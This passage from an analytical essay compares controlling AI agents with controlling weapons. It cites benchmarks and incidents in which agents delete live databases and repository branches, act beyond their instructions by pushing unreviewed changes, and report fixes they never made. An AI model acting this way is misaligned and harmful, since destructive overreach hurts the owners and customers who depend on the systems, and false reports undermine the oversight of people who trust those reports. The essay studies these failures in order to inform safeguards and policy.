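Honest users remove safeguards that annoy them. Many Claude Code sessions, for example, run with every permission request switched off. Users are more likely to keep a backup that runs silently than permission requests that interrupt them 200 times a day.

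### Controls outside the model

Sytsma recommends using the delay that restrictions create to control what else someone needs to cause harm with AI, since those things may stay scarce after the model becomes common. A person with a model's help still needs materials and equipment to make a biological weapon, and a company that sells custom DNA can refuse a suspicious order. This approach is weaker against hacking, which needs little besides a computer and a target.

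The equivalent protection against accidents is to limit what any software can do to a machine or an account. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a water main gets too high, even if the agent controlling the pumps detects no problem. A bank can enforce the shop's daily cap on refunds. Both limits work regardless of which model is running or who published it.

The people an accident would hurt can also be better protected. For example, a company that has replaced its default passwords is safer from both criminals and somebody else's badly contained test.

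The shop's customers can't inspect its software, but safeguards can make them harder to harm. If a payment company holds the card numbers, a bad merge can't expose them. If the database company keeps 30 days of history regardless of the shop's settings, a mistake that goes unnoticed for two weeks can still be reversed. And if the shop's system emails the old contact address whenever a delivery address changes, the customer in Leeds can object before her brake pads are sent to Cardiff.

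## Where does the comparison with weapons break down?

Unlike a government that sells a missile, a developer that publishes a model's weights distributes copies and keeps the original. AI differs from weapons in several other ways, some of which make it easier to control.

| Property | Missile battery | AI agent | Effect on control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each one needs a factory | A copy costs almost nothing | Harder |
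| Purpose | Shooting down aircraft and missiles | Almost any office task | Harder |
| Users | At least 89 militaries | Over a billion people use AI of some kind | Harder |
| Pace of change | Years between major versions | Months | Harder to teach, easier to fix |
| Rules for safe use | Decades old, with known faults | Suppliers are still working them out | Harder |
| Supplier's reach after delivery | Inspections, if the buyer allows them | Constant for a hosted model, none for a private copy | Easier if hosted |
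| Help for an unskilled operator | Displays and alarms | It can explain, warn, ask or refuse | Easier, if it does so |
| Choices the machine makes | Few, and its designers fixed them | Many, including how to do the job | Harder and easier |

### What makes AI harder to control

Free copying matters most for misuse, since few unprepared operators would run their own copy of a large model. For an unprepared operator like the bicycle shop, the variety of uses probably matters more. A country that can't buy a Patriot battery loses some air defence but its farms and offices carry on, whereas a firm that can't use a general-purpose model loses help with email, accounts, translation and code, even if only one of those uses worried the regulator.

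In the earlier example, 50,000 operators caused an expected $25 million of damage a year, or $500 each. If an agent is worth more than $500 a year to the average operator, banning it costs more than the accidents it would have caused. An agent that saves an hour a week is worth $520 a year even if the hour is worth only $10. But this calculation doesn't account for the fact that the operator gets the benefit while somebody else may suffer the accident.

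Unlike a missile supplier, an AI supplier can't know all its customers by name. Most of its users only ask questions, but many of them could be running an agent after the next software update.

Models also change faster than anyone can write a course about them. An Israeli officer needed 31 months to qualify on Patriot. In that time, OpenAI at its 2026 pace could repeat the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 six times. Even two products built on the same model can behave differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. On incompletely described tasks, switching from one harness to another raised a DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

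However, fast change also lets developers respond to failures sooner. The US Navy spent seven years studying the human factors in the Vincennes shootdown, while Replit announced a fix within days of its AI agent deleting Jason Lemkin's data.

There is also no settled doctrine to teach operators. Large developers have run badly contained tests themselves, and Anthropic's internal log of its own agents' mishaps includes errors much like those customers make. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database.

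Nobody can yet teach operators with confidence how far to trust a particular AI agent with a particular job. Otherwise, the contrast with weapons training is easy to overstate. Armies taught Patriot crews the wrong lesson for a decade, and operators of AI agents can already be taught to use narrow permissions and backups, which are much older than the agents.

### Can the system supply the skill its operator lacks?

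The best reason to hope that AI will be safer than a weapon in unskilled hands is that it could warn its operator of a problem before acting, and that the supplier can monitor, correct and withdraw a hosted model. The operator of the missile launcher in Tehran had no warning from the system that its radar was misaligned, whereas the bicycle shop's agent could in principle notice that there is no recent backup, explain why that matters, and wait.

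Models have the knowledge to warn owners about dangerous actions. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents passed over 98% of tests of whether they could identify an action as dangerous, such as running a command that deletes every file on a computer, but fewer than 26% of tests of whether they avoided such actions while working. An owner who asks whether a merge can be undone will therefore probably get a good answer, but the owners who most need the warning are the least likely to ask.

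Few experiments had real novices use the AI, but several used the kind of instruction a novice might give. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and how much damage a mistake would do. The agents acted without a person approving their actions.

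When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of those runs the agent changed something it should have left alone. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread and be impossible to undo (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A good technician told to "delete the old one" on a live system would ask which one, and would be more careful if customers depended on it.

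Most of these models were small or cheap, so their results may be out of date. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 150 harmless requests. In one, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and doesn't add anything twice if run again. An agent can satisfy this by emptying the file it copied from, which the user never asked it to change. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the particular harm the researchers were looking for.

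That figure comes from a test of how often newer models avoid traps that caught older ones, so it is not an everyday accident rate. The researchers had adjusted each request until a weaker model did the damage, then kept the cases that other models rated as the best tests. The newer models still fell into most of the traps, although Claude Opus 5 did so less often (56% of tasks) than its predecessor, Opus 4.8 (72%). The finding also makes it risky to rely on the operator to notice trouble, because the finished job looks correct.

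### Limits that the owner never mentions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people seldom list everything an agent must not do. A beginner may not know what belongs on the list. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by removing different parts of the same 48 tasks. When the instructions stated the limits, agents obeyed them in 98.7% of runs. When the limits were missing, agents finished the work about as often but stayed within the unstated limits in only 4.7% of runs. None of the 2,880 runs both finished the job and respected the limits.

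It is a little harsh to mark an agent against rules that nobody gave it, but the agent could have asked for them. Across all types of missing or ambiguous information, agents in three of the four harnesses asked a question in only about one in ten runs. Huang and colleagues estimate that when the limits were missing, full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised success from zero to 3.2%.

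The 98.7% is the more useful number because, if agents usually obey stated limits, someone other than the shop's owner can state them. A supplier of customer-support software could write "never merge records without a backup" into the instructions for all 3,000 of its shops. Such additions helped in several experiments. The guidelines and purpose-built tools in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reduced coding agents' misbehaviour by up to 52%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), explicit safety reminders made most models safer, though some kinds of risk barely changed. A written limit is still weaker than denying the agent's account permission to merge.

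Whether an agent asks questions also depends partly on its supplier. In tests by Ji and colleagues, one small OpenAI model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 10.5% in another company's. They suspect the difference arises because OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit way to ask. Some products already do this fairly well; Digital Watch reported that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it.

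An agent is less dependable as a judge of its own work. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected real incidents, 15.7% of which involved deception, such as an agent reporting a fix it had never made. A second agent may not catch this. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that agents "barely tell right from wrong" when they review code. Anthropic's automatic check did much better in the experiment with planted commands, perhaps because judging whether one command is dangerous is easier than judging whether a whole piece of work is correct.

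Novices may also benefit less from the same help. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals analysing data and found that experts questioned the agent's output, while novices pasted in the task and accepted the result. For now, an agent can give good advice to an operator who knows roughly what to worry about, but it can't be relied on to protect one who doesn't.

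### Who is the operator?

Patriot's computer made decisions too, but its designers had fixed the options in advance. An AI agent also chooses how to do the job. In the Claude Code sessions Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. The bicycle shop's owner decides that the customer list needs tidying, and the agent probably decides whether to delete the old records afterwards.

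Some of these choices go well beyond the request. A user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) had allowed an agent to edit some files, but it also saved the changes to the project's history and sent them to the shared repository before the user had reviewed them. Competent users may also give agents this much freedom. In Anthropic's study, each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

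It is even harder to separate the operator's decisions from the AI's when agents give orders to other agents. Anthropic explains that a helper agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. If the owner types "tidy up the customer list" and the main agent tells a helper to merge 1,400 named pairs of records, the helper has a clear order that no human gave. Anthropic's automatic check therefore examines the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still be recognised as that agent's own idea.

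Controls that apply only to people are less effective for AI agents, because the agent makes most of the decisions about how the work gets done, and an exam for the owner would not cover those. But a supplier can improve an agent for all its customers at once, which no army can do with its crews.

### Would a competence test be fair?

Nuclear controls rested on a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the treaty became possible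 only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

A competence test for AI operators could look like another Baruch Plan. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all 50 top-ranked models. Their governments and companies would probably write the test, and could easily make it suit their own large firms. They might also attach conditions unrelated to skill, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the United Arab Emirates accepted as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Gomes argues that restrictions designed for rich countries can deepen other countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure and rules without making anyone safer.

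The reply is that accidents harm bystanders who never agreed to the risk. The passengers on Flight PS752 had no say in who operated the launcher. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the company. Most of the people whom an unprepared hospital or water utility might harm live nearby, so exempting poor countries from a test would leave their own citizens less protected.

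Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to. The bystander argument supports testing operators, but not letting Washington or a model's supplier set and mark the test. Gomes wants regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, to verify that AI chips comply with agreed rules, and development banks to help pay for the first projects. Local examiners could test operators in the same way, so a clinic in Malawi would not need an American examiner to check that it can restore a backup. A fair test would also have to cover the suppliers, given their record in 2026.

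Fairness also matters in practice, because a country that dislikes an AI test can use an open model instead, without the supervision that comes with a hosted one. Countries that disliked the nuclear bargain in 1968 had no such easy alternative, since building a bomb took years and a great deal of money.

### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons usually object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but finds the analogy useful in ways that don't depend on close similarity. It provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. Hatz also finds the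 many objections to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, useful because they identify what an AI inspector couldn't do.

This defence is reasonable but incomplete. The review included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so the 43 works are unlikely to include any by scholars who think the comparison is a waste of time. The review also describes how authors use the analogy but does not test whether their proposals would work.

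The part of this literature most relevant to unprepared operators is about power stations rather than bombs. Hatz describes a fairly new and optimistic group of studies on domestic safety rules. One recommends "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show in advance that a risk is below an agreed limit. Weapons are a poor source for such rules because they are meant to do damage and the main worry is who has them.

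### What carries over

The lessons from weapons that still apply to AI despite these differences are mostly about people. People tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and cheap copying and a billion users don't change that. With both technologies, warnings about known faults have also failed to reach many of the people who needed them.

Precautions that work no matter who is in charge, such as closed airspace and automatic backups, carry over especially well from weapons to AI. But someone has to arrange them beforehand, and an unprepared operator often can't be relied on to do it.

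The need to decide in advance what counts as an accident also applies to both weapons and AI. One study in Hatz's review, which draws on nuclear power and aviation, recommends that AI developers settle beforehand which events they must report. The lack of such a rule has already muddled both the State Department's record of problems with American arms and the count of AI break-ins in 2026.
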